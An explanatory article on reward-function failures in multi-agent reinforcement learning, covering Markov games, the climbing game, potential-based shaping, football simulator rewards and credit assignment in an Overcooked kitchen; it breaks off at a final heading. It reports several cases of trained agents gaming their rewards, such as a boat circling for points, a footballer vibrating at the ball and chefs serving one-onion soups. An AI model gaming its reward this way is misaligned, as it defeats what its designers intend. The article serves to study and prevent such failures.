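# Why hand-designed reward functions fail in multi-agent reinforcement learning

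## What a reward function is and how it can fail with several learners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most points. The rule that turns events into points is called a reward function. A person usually writes this rule by hand, for example giving one point for a goal and deducting a small amount for every second that passes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Engineers have applied MARL to robots that carry loads together and to urban traffic control, and much of the research uses games. Hand-written rewards go wrong even with a single agent. Having several agents adds more ways to fail, and a team can behave badly even when its reward function has no flaws.

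### Agents, returns and Markov games

An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward) and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some discount factor γ slightly below 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, usually written J. Anything else the designer cares about influences training only if it affects J.

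The model described so far is a Markov decision process, the standard model for one agent. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this model can represent other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour, and proposed a more general model, the Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step, all the agents act at once, and their choices form the joint action. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the joint action. Each agent's reward also depends on the joint action.

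Littman studied two agents with opposed goals. At the other extreme, all the agents receive the same number, a team reward. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) call such a game fully cooperative in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one in *M3HF* for agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. In every version of the game, agent i's expected return, Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), depends on its own policy πᵢ and the policies π₋ᵢ of all the others, so it can drop even when agent i's own policy hasn't changed.

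### Misspecified rewards and learning failures

A designer writes a reward function to produce the behaviour they want, and an algorithm then trains the agents on it. Either step can fail. A reward is misspecified when its highest-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour the designer wanted. A learning failure happens when the wanted behaviour would score highest, but the agents finish training with some other behaviour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates reward design from algorithm design in much the same way. Wang and colleagues start from a learning failure. The reward in their setting is known, but it is so sparse or complex that agents may learn slowly or settle for poor behaviour.

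An observer who only watches the trained agent can easily confuse these. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. One agent crosses a grid of 25 cells to the opposite corner, which takes eight steps. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each ordinary step. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode, normally with a reward of −10. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten runs.

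Going to the goal was still the best policy under the reward as written, although the result looks like a case of a bad reward and Jueng at first took it for one. The nearest pit is four steps away, and with γ = 0.95 the walk there has a return of 0.95³ × 5 minus the step costs, or about 4.0. The longer walk to the goal has a return of 6.38. The agent seldom learned to go to the goal because the pits were closer and kept ending the episode. Jueng then raised the pit reward to +20, which raised the return of the walk to the pit to 16.86. The agent again ended in a pit ten times out of ten, this time correctly. The best policy switches from goal to pit at a pit reward of 7.774, so better exploration would have got the agent to the goal only below that figure. Above it, exploring better makes the agent more certain to choose the pit.

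A computer can work out the exact best policy for an environment of 25 cells, but not for a football match. A rougher test for larger cases is to compare how the odd behaviour and the intended behaviour score under the written reward. If the odd behaviour scores higher, the reward is misspecified, and if it scores lower, the agents failed to learn.

The boat race CoastRunners is the best-known example of a reward function failing with a single agent. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by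 completing the course in the normal way. The reward was at fault because it gave more points for circling than for finishing the race.

Behaviour like the boat's, which scores highly on the written reward but defeats its purpose, is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. A pair of reward functions is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Switching from π to π′ then raises J₁, the return under one function (the written reward), and lowers J₂, the return under the other (what the designer values).

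Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the omission can't do harm, because a worse cleaning plan never scores higher than a better one. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the second.

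This is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that involve chance, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically any hand-written reward is hackable in this sense, so a designer can't predict much about training from the label alone. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to ordinary use. It covers only written rewards that correlate with the true one under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

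Flaws in the environment also belong with misspecified rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed scoring rule from a flawed environment, such as one with a bug that lets the agent skip the challenge, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the rewards and the environment together specify the task. In practice, the difference is whether the designer has to fix the scoring rule or the environment.

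Misspecified rewards and learning failures also interact. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the designer's intention. Fixing a learning failure can therefore expose an existing flaw in the reward. It can also create a new flaw, as when a designer adds rewards for intermediate events to help agents learn (reward shaping) and the agents pursue those rewards instead of the intended goal.

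### What several learners add

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action caused an outcome. A lone agent has to consider only its own earlier actions, while an agent in a team has to consider everyone's. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, imagine two robots lifting a tabletop together and ask how the designer should divide the credit. A team reward doesn't divide it, so an agent that stood idle receives the same reward as the one that did the lifting. Matignon and colleagues note that in fully cooperative games an agent's reward often depends much less on its own actions than on those of the others, which leaves it little to learn from. Individual rewards give a clearer signal, but the designer has to decide how much credit each agent deserves and may decide wrongly. One attempted solution is to use difference rewards, which credit each agent with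 what it added to the team's result.

Another problem is non-stationarity. From one agent's viewpoint, the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning. An agent estimates how good an action is from occasions when its partners behaved in a particular way, so the estimate becomes out of date when their behavior changes. Many people still apply single-agent algorithms to teams, on the grounds that the other agents are just part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, explains that this holds exactly while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but does not hold during a training run in which everyone is learning. Most convergence guarantees for single-agent algorithms assume a stationary environment, so they don't apply to such a run.

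Exploration makes the environment even noisier. Agents sometimes have to try random actions to discover which ones work. Matignon and colleagues observe that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring at a given moment is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, that is 19 percent with two agents and 65 percent with ten. In a team of ten, an agent following its best policy therefore sees a teammate act randomly on most steps.

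The number of joint actions also grows with the number of agents. Seven agents with six actions each have 6⁷ = 279,936 joint actions in every state. If each agent keeps values only for its own actions, they need just 42 values per state, which is why people like independent learners. Each of those values, however, averages over whatever the agent's partners might have been doing. Storing a value for each joint action avoids this, but *QSIM* (2026) notes that agents rarely try most joint actions and so estimate their values badly.

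The number of joint actions doesn't always grow with the number of agents. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the counterexample of a system with 1,000 controls, each with k settings. Dividing the controls among more agents leaves the number of joint actions at k¹⁰⁰⁰, but it adds the need to coordinate.

Finally, learning may have more than one possible stopping point. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If there is only one agent, its equilibrium policy is the best policy. Several agents can reach an equilibrium where each would lose by changing alone but all would gain by changing together, even when they share one reward.

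Having several equilibria is sometimes harmless. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) trained pairs of agents on a game that gives each agent a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The pairs coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two possible matches in about half of the trials. A central planner would have no coordination problem here, because it picks the joint action as a whole. Garrido-Merchán points out that, in such games, knowing the best achievable score does not settle which part each independent learner will play.

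### The climbing game

Multiple equilibria cause serious problems in another game from the same paper. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the cell for that pair of actions.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

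The reward correctly reflects the designer's goal, which is for the agents to get the highest payoff in the table, 11, by both playing action 1. Both agents receive the same payoff, there is only one state, and each choice is rewarded immediately, so neither conflicting interests nor delay can explain what follows.

Claus and Boutilier used a simple form of Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a. After playing a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate slightly towards r: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is a small learning rate. The agent picks actions with high estimates more often, and explores less over time.

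At the start both agents act more or less at random. Matignon and colleagues calculate that the row player's three actions average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 against a random partner. The same calculation for the column player gives −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Action 3 therefore looks best to both agents. Action 1 looks bad because it can lead to −30, even though both agents playing it gives the best payoff, 11. For either agent, action 1 becomes better than action 3 only if the other already plays action 1 most of the time. Suppose the column player plays action 1 with probability p and divides the remaining plays evenly between its other two actions. The row player's action 1 then averages 26p − 15 and its action 3 averages 2.5 − 2.5p, so action 1 is better only when p exceeds about 0.61.

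So the pair starts by settling on action 3, with a payoff of 5, but this isn't an equilibrium. While the column player stays on action 3, the row player eventually discovers that action 2 yields 6 and switches to it. The column player then discovers that its own action 2 yields 7 and switches too. (Claus and Boutilier print the table the other way round, so their agent B moves first.) The agents then stay at 7, because either would lose by switching alone, and to reach 11 both would have to switch to action 1 in the same round. If each agent still acts at random a tenth of the time, an agent that tries action 1 will find its partner on action 2 in about 93 percent of cases and receive about −27.6 on average. Further exploration of this kind reinforces the agents' preference for action 2.

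Claus and Boutilier prove that, under standard conditions on learning rates and exploration, their learners almost surely reach some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. They also trained agents that see each other's actions and keep a separate value for every joint action, but these did not do much better. Such an agent may estimate the payoff of 11 accurately. But it values each of its own actions by the average payoff, weighted by how often its partner has played each action, so if the partner never plays action 1, the 11 does not affect its choice.

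Later experiments mostly agree. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of ordinary independent Q-learning on the climbing game, with exploration settings tuned for the best results, and the agents found the 11 in 16 percent of them. Neural networks don't remove the difficulty. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), three deep-learning algorithms scored exactly 175 on the climbing game, which matches 25 rounds at 7 each. Scoring 11 in every round would have given 275. Independent Q-learning averaged 195 with a wide spread, so some of its runs must have averaged more than 7 per round.

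Whether agents settle for a poor equilibrium seems to depend a good deal on the details of training, as well as on the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has two equilibria worth 10 and a safe one worth 2, with a penalty k when the agents aim for different 10s. When k was −25 or lower, the algorithms in the 2020 benchmark ended up at the safe 2. Yet Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learners to reach a 10 in 97 percent of trials with k at −100, by carefully choosing how fast exploration decreased. They add that changing one setting could undo this success.

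Better learning rules exist. In distributed Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues tested, each agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result and ignores bad results, on the assumption that a partner's mistake caused them. Agents using this rule found the 11 in every trial. When the middle cell's reward varied at random around an average of 7, they succeeded in only 7 percent of trials, because an agent that ignores bad results mistakes a lucky draw for the cell's true value. The rule works when partners are the only cause of bad results, which is rarely the case outside small games.

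Replacing both −30s in the table with 0 isn't enough to stop the team getting stuck at 7. The row player's actions would then average 3.7, 4.3 and 1.7 against a random partner, so the row player would lean towards action 2, and the column player's best reply to action 2 is the cell worth 7. If the −30 stood for two robots colliding, the edited reward would also be misspecified, because it would no longer penalize collisions.

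## Football: paying players to touch the ball and move it forward

If the only reward is a point for each goal, an untrained football team can play match after match without scoring, and so learn nothing about which of its passes and tackles were good. Designers therefore tend to use reward shaping. Getting the ball is an obvious thing to reward, but it is also a textbook example of shaping gone wrong. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture for a course at Brown University, describes a robot footballer that was rewarded for scoring and given an extra reward for getting the ball. It learned to stay at the ball and "vibrate", touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score.

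Suppose a player earns 0.1 points for each touch and 1 for each goal. A player who touches the ball 50 times and never shoots earns 5 points, as much as for five goals, so the reward is misspecified. Lowering the touch reward is only a partial fix. For one goal to be worth more than 50 touches, each touch must earn less than 0.02. But in a match of 3,000 steps, a player who touches the ball on every other step gets 1,500 touches, so each touch would have to earn less than about 0.0007. A reward that small probably does little to lead a beginner to the ball.

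### Making the loop worth nothing

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999, which Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, restate and extend to teams. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

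F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 0.1 while the robot footballer is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with no discounting for now (γ = 1). Reaching the ball then adds 0.1 to the player's reward, and stepping away subtracts 0.1. Fifty touches, each followed by a step away, add up to 0, while a goal still earns a reward of 1.

This still holds with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the player gains 0.099 by arriving at the ball and loses 0.1 by leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 0.099, so the two cancel. This works only because F contains the same γ that the agent uses. If the designer left γ out of F, every round trip would give a net gain of 0.001, and the player would again have a very small reason to vibrate.

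The same cancellation happens along any path. Over two steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels. Over T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and as T grows the first term goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies identically. The best policy remains the best, and potential-based shaping passes even the strict test of Skalse and colleagues.

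The proof has conditions that designers can easily break. F has to come from a potential over states, with the agent's own discount factor. When episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so if a match can stop in states with different potentials, the agent gains by steering towards an ending with a high one. Setting Φ to 0 in every final state removes that incentive. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the earlier proofs also assume a state's potential stays fixed. A designer who wants to revise Φ during training can keep the cancellation by subtracting the same amount on leaving a state as was credited on arrival.

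Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) note in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* that, for a single agent, the potential-based form is both sufficient and necessary for leaving the best policy unchanged. "Necessary" means that any other shaping rule of this kind will change the best policy in some environment, though it may do no harm in a particular game.

Rewarding progress comes close to this form. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes rewarding walking robots for each reduction in the distance from robot to ball and from ball to goal. If an increase in distance brings a penalty as large as the reward for the same reduction, the reward is the change in a potential equal to minus the distance, apart from discounting. A robot then gains nothing by repeatedly approaching the ball and backing away, but if increases carry no penalty,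 it gains reward on each approach.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In tests on a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based terms than with ordinary shaping. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale, so the designer did not have to choose the weights as carefully.

### The same equilibria, but perhaps a different one

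With several learners there may be no single best policy to preserve, so Devlin and Kudenko ask how shaping affects the Nash equilibria. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever agent i does, so a change of policy that didn't increase its return without shaping won't increase it with shaping. This is true for each agent separately, so the set of equilibria stays the same however many agents receive shaping.

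However, potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learner with this shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial Q-value estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. A lone learner with poor initial estimates takes longer to learn but, under the usual convergence guarantees, still finds the best policy. In a team, an agent's initial estimates influence what it tries, and so what its partners experience, which can lead the group to a different equilibrium.

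The experiment uses a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky state where both agents simultaneously pick one of two actions. They receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe route and the two ways of matching. Over 100 runs, Q-learners without shaping reached the best outcome 72 percent of the time. Adding a potential that made the matched state look promising raised this to 100 percent, while a potential that made the mismatched state look promising lowered it to 0.

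The badly shaped agents learned to take the safe route. They did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents needed 29,000 to settle on any policy. Devlin and Kudenko then tried extra rewards that were not potential-based, including 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching. With these rewards, a mismatch earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 10 + 10 = 20 for a match, so the agents learned to mismatch.

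Potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium, including the bad ones. It can't help in the climbing game, where independent learners get stuck at a payoff of 7, because the game has only one state and F adds the same constant to every cell of the table. Football has many states, so a potential can have more effect there. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested this in KeepAway, a small-sided game in which one team tries to keep the ball, with shaping that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates and take on specific roles.

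### SCORING and CHECKPOINT

Much of the later work on football uses a free 3D simulator from Google, described in *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019). A full match has eleven players a side and lasts 3,000 steps, and the usual opponent is a rule-based bot at one of three difficulty levels. The simulator comes with two reward functions. SCORING gives +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. CHECKPOINT adds to this up to 1 point for bringing the ball forward. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal and gives 0.1 the first time in an episode that the team has the ball in each region. When the team scores, it also receives any of these bonuses it has not yet collected.

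The once-per-episode limit removes the vibrating footballer's incentive, since a player who dribbles back and forth across a boundary earns 0.1 on the first crossing and nothing afterwards. It also caps the bonuses at the value of one goal. Because the team has to possess the ball in a region, kicking it upfield to an opponent earns nothing. Awarding any uncollected bonuses when the team scores avoids penalizing long shots. Without this rule, a player who scored from the fourth region would receive 1.4, and one who dribbled through all ten regions before scoring would receive 2. With it, both receive 2.

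The result is close to potential-based shaping but doesn't qualify. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of bonuses collected so far. Each bonus then equals the increase in Φ, as potential-based shaping requires when γ = 1. But the team keeps its bonuses when the episode ends, and their total depends on how it played. To satisfy the theorem, the simulator would have to subtract that total at the end of the episode.

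This can matter in short drills. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses CHECKPOINT in a drill where an attacker faces a goalkeeper and five defenders, and the episode ends as soon as the attacker scores or loses the ball. Suppose that a shot from the fourth region would go in half the time, and that the attacker could always dribble to the tenth region but would then score only 40 percent of the time. Shooting early is better under SCORING, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. Under CHECKPOINT, dribbling is better, with an expected reward of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 against 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. A goal brings the total to 2 in both cases, but an attacker who fails to score keeps 1 after dribbling and only 0.4 after shooting early.

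In a full match, the bonuses add between 0 and 1 to the return, so, ignoring discounting, the best policy under CHECKPOINT can be at most one goal per match worse than the best policy under SCORING. The measured gains from CHECKPOINT were often larger than that. Kurach and colleagues trained an algorithm called IMPALA for 500 million steps with each reward and evaluated the results on goals alone. Against the hard bot, it lost by an average of 0.47 goals with SCORING and won by 3.15 with CHECKPOINT. Against the easy bot, its average winning margin rose from 5.14 to 12.83. CHECKPOINT produced much better football despite being slightly wrong as a reward, because the difficulty of learning from goals alone was the bigger obstacle.

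The benefit was uneven, though. A version of Q-learning with neural networks gained about one goal against the hard bot and lost about one against the easy bot. After only 20 million steps, IMPALA did worse with CHECKPOINT than with SCORING at all three levels.

Kurach and colleagues also found a loophole that no bonus rule would have closed. In these matches the algorithm controlled one player at a time, and the simulator's built-in rules controlled the teammates. An early version included an action for switching players in defence. Policies tended to use it to hand control back to the built-in rules, so the designers removed it.

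### Teams that keep the ball and never attack

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared the two rewards in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, using learned policies to control every player except the goalkeeper. In all six small scenarios they tested, such as a corner kick or three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, the denser reward, CHECKPOINT, gave higher and steadier win rates than SCORING, averaged over five algorithms. They then used CHECKPOINT for full matches against the built-in bot. The best algorithm won 99.3 percent of matches with five players a side and 59.7 percent with eleven. Two other algorithms, which estimate the value of actions much as Q-learning does, won no matches of either size.

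Those figures come from one benchmark in 2023, and earlier systems had already done better. Song and colleagues mention some that beat the strongest bot at eleven a side, including TiZero. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), TiZero needed 45 days of training on a lot of hardware. It relied on a hand-made sequence of practice scenarios, self-play, limits on the available actions and reward shaping, so its success can't be attributed to the reward alone.

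In five-a-side matches with SCORING alone, the teams consistently learned to hold on to the ball without moving forward or attacking. This looks a lot like the vibrating footballer, but here the agents failed to learn even though the reward was right. Under SCORING, a team that holds the ball for the whole match has a return of 0, while a team that wins has a positive return. The results with CHECKPOINT show that the same algorithms can produce teams that win nearly every match.

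Song and colleagues suggest that beginners rarely score but concede early and often, which teaches them to play safe. The problem was milder with eleven players, probably because more players make an accidental goal more likely. A designer who misread the behaviour as reward hacking might add a penalty for holding the ball, which would alter a correct reward and still leave the team without any experience of scoring.

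Defenders can go wrong in a similar way. Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, trained four defenders against six attackers controlled by the built-in bot. They kept the goalkeeper still so that saves wouldn't spare the defenders the penalty for bad defending. With goal difference as the only reward, all four defenders ran at the player with the ball, so one pass into the space behind them left an attacker free in front of goal. Charging at the ball sometimes wins it, and a penalty that arrives only with a goal doesn't identify which defender should have stayed back.

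Gu and colleagues added a reward for controlling dangerous space. For each square of the pitch, they multiplied the probability that the attackers would control the ball there by the estimated value of possession there, then summed the results. A lower total means better defending. Training with this reward reduced the average deficit against the hard bot from 0.40 to 0.15 goals per episode, and the defenders no longer all charged straight at the ball.

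The signal uses the level of danger at every step, whereas potential-based shaping would use the change in danger, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Episodes also end whenever someone commits a foul. If defenders lose reward for danger at each step, they can avoid losing more by fouling quickly. The results don't suggest that the defenders learned to do this, and they did concede fewer goals.

Researchers were still using both kinds of reward in 2026, often in small scenarios. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards only goals in the three-against-one drill and two counterattacks. *HiComm* (2026), which studies communication between agents, trains on the denser reward in a counterattack but reports a win rate that counts only goals. This is a sensible check on a shaped reward because a team can't raise its win rate by collecting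 bonuses, although the bonuses still affect which policy it learns.

Full matches remain hard in at least one simulator. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected the long-running RoboCup 2D football simulator to current learning software. They include an optional reward for increases in the value of possession, which is closer to a potential-based reward than rewarding the value itself would be. After 30 million steps of eleven-a-side training, two widely used algorithms were losing to a hand-coded team by almost 13 goals a match. Song and colleagues trained for 100 million steps against a different opponent, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether performance improved or declined between 2023 and 2026.

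### Writing a style of play into the reward

Song and colleagues' eleven-a-side teams won by having one player dribble through a weak point while the others distracted defenders. The researchers wanted more passing and more varied play, so they wrote additional reward terms to combine in different ways for different teams.

| Term | What it pays | Behaviour it was meant to produce |
|---|---|---|
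| Distance to the ball | Minus the player's distance from the ball | Pressing the opponent |
| Goal difference | The difference in goals, in one recipe paid at the end | Attacking |
| Possession | +1 for gaining the ball, −1 for losing it | Keeping the ball |
| Role-weighted scoring | Forwards take 50% of the penalty for conceding, defenders get 50% of the reward for scoring | Holding a formation |
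| Passing | +1 for a completed pass, −1 for a failed one | Passing more |
| Assist | +1 for a pass that leads directly to a goal | Setting up teammates |

Some of these terms are safer than others. The possession term works much like a potential that is 1 for the player with the ball and 0 for everyone else, so a player gains nothing overall by repeatedly winning and losing the ball. The passing term can be exploited in the same way as the vibrating footballer's reward, but with two players. Two defenders who complete 50 short passes to each other collect 50 rewards. An assist earns a reward only when a goal follows, so players can't farm it without scoring. Role-weighted scoring gives up the single team reward. For a forward, one goal scored makes up for two conceded, while a defender needs two goals scored to make up for one conceded. Teammates can then disagree about whether an attack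 is worth the risk, a problem with any scheme for dividing credit.

Song and colleagues added the distance term, with a weight of 0.1, to produce high pressing, and it worked as intended. The resulting teams bunched together and chased the ball, all ten outfield players at once in the eleven-a-side version. Gu and colleagues' defenders had done much the same without any such term, but there it was a mistake. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) avoids rewarding crowding by giving the reward for speed towards the ball only to the player on each team who is closest to it.

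Another precaution is to keep rewards for style small. *SLICR* (2026) trains six-player teams with different defensive styles by adding a behavioural reward at each step with a weight of 0.001. If the behavioural score never exceeds 1, a team would need at least 1,000 steps to earn as much from style as the +1 it gets for winning the ball. The episode ends when the team wins the ball, so players can't give it up and win it back to collect the +1 again.

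Song and colleagues used their style terms only in the first of two training phases, when they ran several rounds of self-play with different reward functions to produce teams that played differently. In the second phase, they trained the team they wanted to improve against a growing set of opponents, some of which had trained to exploit its weaknesses. A varied set of opponents matters because a team can learn to beat one opponent and little else. For example, Kurach and colleagues had trained an agent that beat an earlier agent by about 12 goals a match but lost narrowly to the built-in bot, which the earlier agent had beaten by four.

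For the second phase, Song and colleagues went back to the SCORING reward alone because they wanted no constraint on what the teams learned and cared only about winning. A reward for pressing is useful while a team is learning to press, but if it stays in place, the team will keep pressing when it would do better to drop back. Removing the reward leaves the team with the skill as a starting point, and whether it keeps that skill then depends on goals. Potential-based shaping similarly changes where learning starts without changing the aim, though no theorem supports the two-phase method. The method also relied on a lot of human judgement, as the researchers tuned away particularly bad behaviour by hand and chose which teams went on to the next round. They warn that others may not be able to reproduce the whole process.

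Rewarding goals again did not make the football realistic either. One five-a-side team kept improving through the second phase by having a player at the back kick long balls at the goal while a teammate ran around in front to distract the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper then failed to save the shots. Song and colleagues released the team as GKBug. The reward counted those goals correctly, and the weakness was in the simulated goalkeeper.

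## Overcooked: paying the wrong cook for the wrong soup

A designer who rewards completed passes in football also has to decide whether the reward goes to the passer, the receiver or the whole team. The simplest choice is to reward the agent that performed the action. This works badly when one agent's job is to enable another's actions, as in a small simulated kitchen where neither of the two chefs can make a meal alone.

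Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the kitchen as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. (Wang and colleagues' salad-making agents work in a different one.) The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns 20 points. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room. One chef, the supplier, has the onions and dishes and must pass them across the counter to the other, the cook, who has the pots and the place to serve.

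Chefs who act at random almost never complete this sequence, so the simulator includes shaping rewards. Putting an ingredient into a pot or fetching a needed dish earns 3 points, and collecting a cooked soup earns 5. Each reward goes to the chef who performed the action. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) trained two chefs with these rewards, plus 20 points per delivery split equally between them. After 409,600 steps (1,024 episodes of 400 steps), the chefs had learned to make the wrong soup.

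### Soup with one onion

In the version of the game that Urgun and Gungor used, a chef can start cooking before all the onions are in the pot. A soup with fewer than three onions earns nothing on delivery, but the chef still gets 5 points for collecting it from the pot. In 150 test episodes, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups. All 407 were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

The reward does not clearly favour one-onion soups, although this looks like reward hacking. If the supplier passes three onions, the cook can make three one-onion soups and earn 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 points. It can also make one proper soup and earn 9 for placing the onions, 5 for collecting the soup and 10 as its half of the delivery, which is also 24. If the supplier collects the 3 points for each dish, it earns 9 from the three one-onion soups and 13 from the proper one. Discounting slightly favours one-onion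 soups for the cook, because their rewards come sooner.

Over a whole episode, though, the trained chefs did far worse than they could have. They delivered about 2.7 soups, worth roughly 22 points to the cook. Chefs that Urgun and Gungor trained with a different reward delivered about 3.3 proper soups per episode, which would have earned the cook about 79 points under the built-in reward. Since the good behaviour scores higher, the chefs failed mostly because they didn't learn it. The 5 points for any cooked soup matter because a one-onion soup is much easier to discover than a proper one.

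### Who gets the points for an onion

The supplier gets nothing for passing an onion across the counter, while the cook gets all 3 points for dropping it into the pot. The supplier's incentive to pass onions is its half of the delivery reward, which arrives only after three onions and a dish have crossed the counter and the cook has done everything else correctly. Chefs early in training rarely get that far. When Urgun and Gungor trained chefs on the delivery reward alone, the chefs scored 0 in every run.

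To test whether the allocation of credit mattered, Urgun and Gungor kept the built-in shaping terms and their sizes but split each reward equally between the chefs. They call this version the manual reward. The team still earned the same points for any given behaviour. The average return, counting only deliveries, was 65.6 with shared credit and 0.4, or about one valid soup in 50 episodes, when only the acting chef got credit. The return was lower with acting-chef credit in all five paired runs, and the 95 percent interval for the drop is 40.9 to 91.6.

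They repeated the test on a more elaborate reward, which a language model had written and which already discouraged invalid soups. For each ingredient placed, this reward gives 3 points to the chef who placed it and another 1.5 to each chef. When the cook places an onion, the shares are therefore:

- cook: 3 + 1.5 = 4.5
- supplier: 1.5
- team total: 6

In the control version, all 6 points go to the cook and the supplier gets 0. Urgun and Gungor kept every other term the same and confirmed, by replaying 120,000 steps, that the change did not alter the team's total shaping reward. The return fell by 67.7 points to 0.4. The chefs' useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier had largely stopped supplying ingredients.

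The supplier's share does not have to be large. Under both rewards that worked, the supplier received 1.5 points for each onion the cook placed. The cook received the same amount under the manual reward and three times as much under the model's reward.

These results depend on the learning algorithm keeping each agent's reward separate. If it adds the chefs' rewards together and trains both on the sum, 4.5 and 1.5 are the same as 6 and 0. The built-in shaping also doesn't always produce a return of 0.4. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) used the same 3, 3 and 5 points, again given to the acting chef, in another simulator's version of Forced Coordination. It reports results only as percentages of the return with this shaping, so that return can't have been zero. Training there lasted about 5 million steps, roughly twelve times as long, and each chef received the full 20 points for a delivery. Either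 difference could have helped the supplier learn that passing onions eventually earns reward. Even so, a reward program written by a language model raised the return by 58 percent.

### Correcting the soup but not the pay

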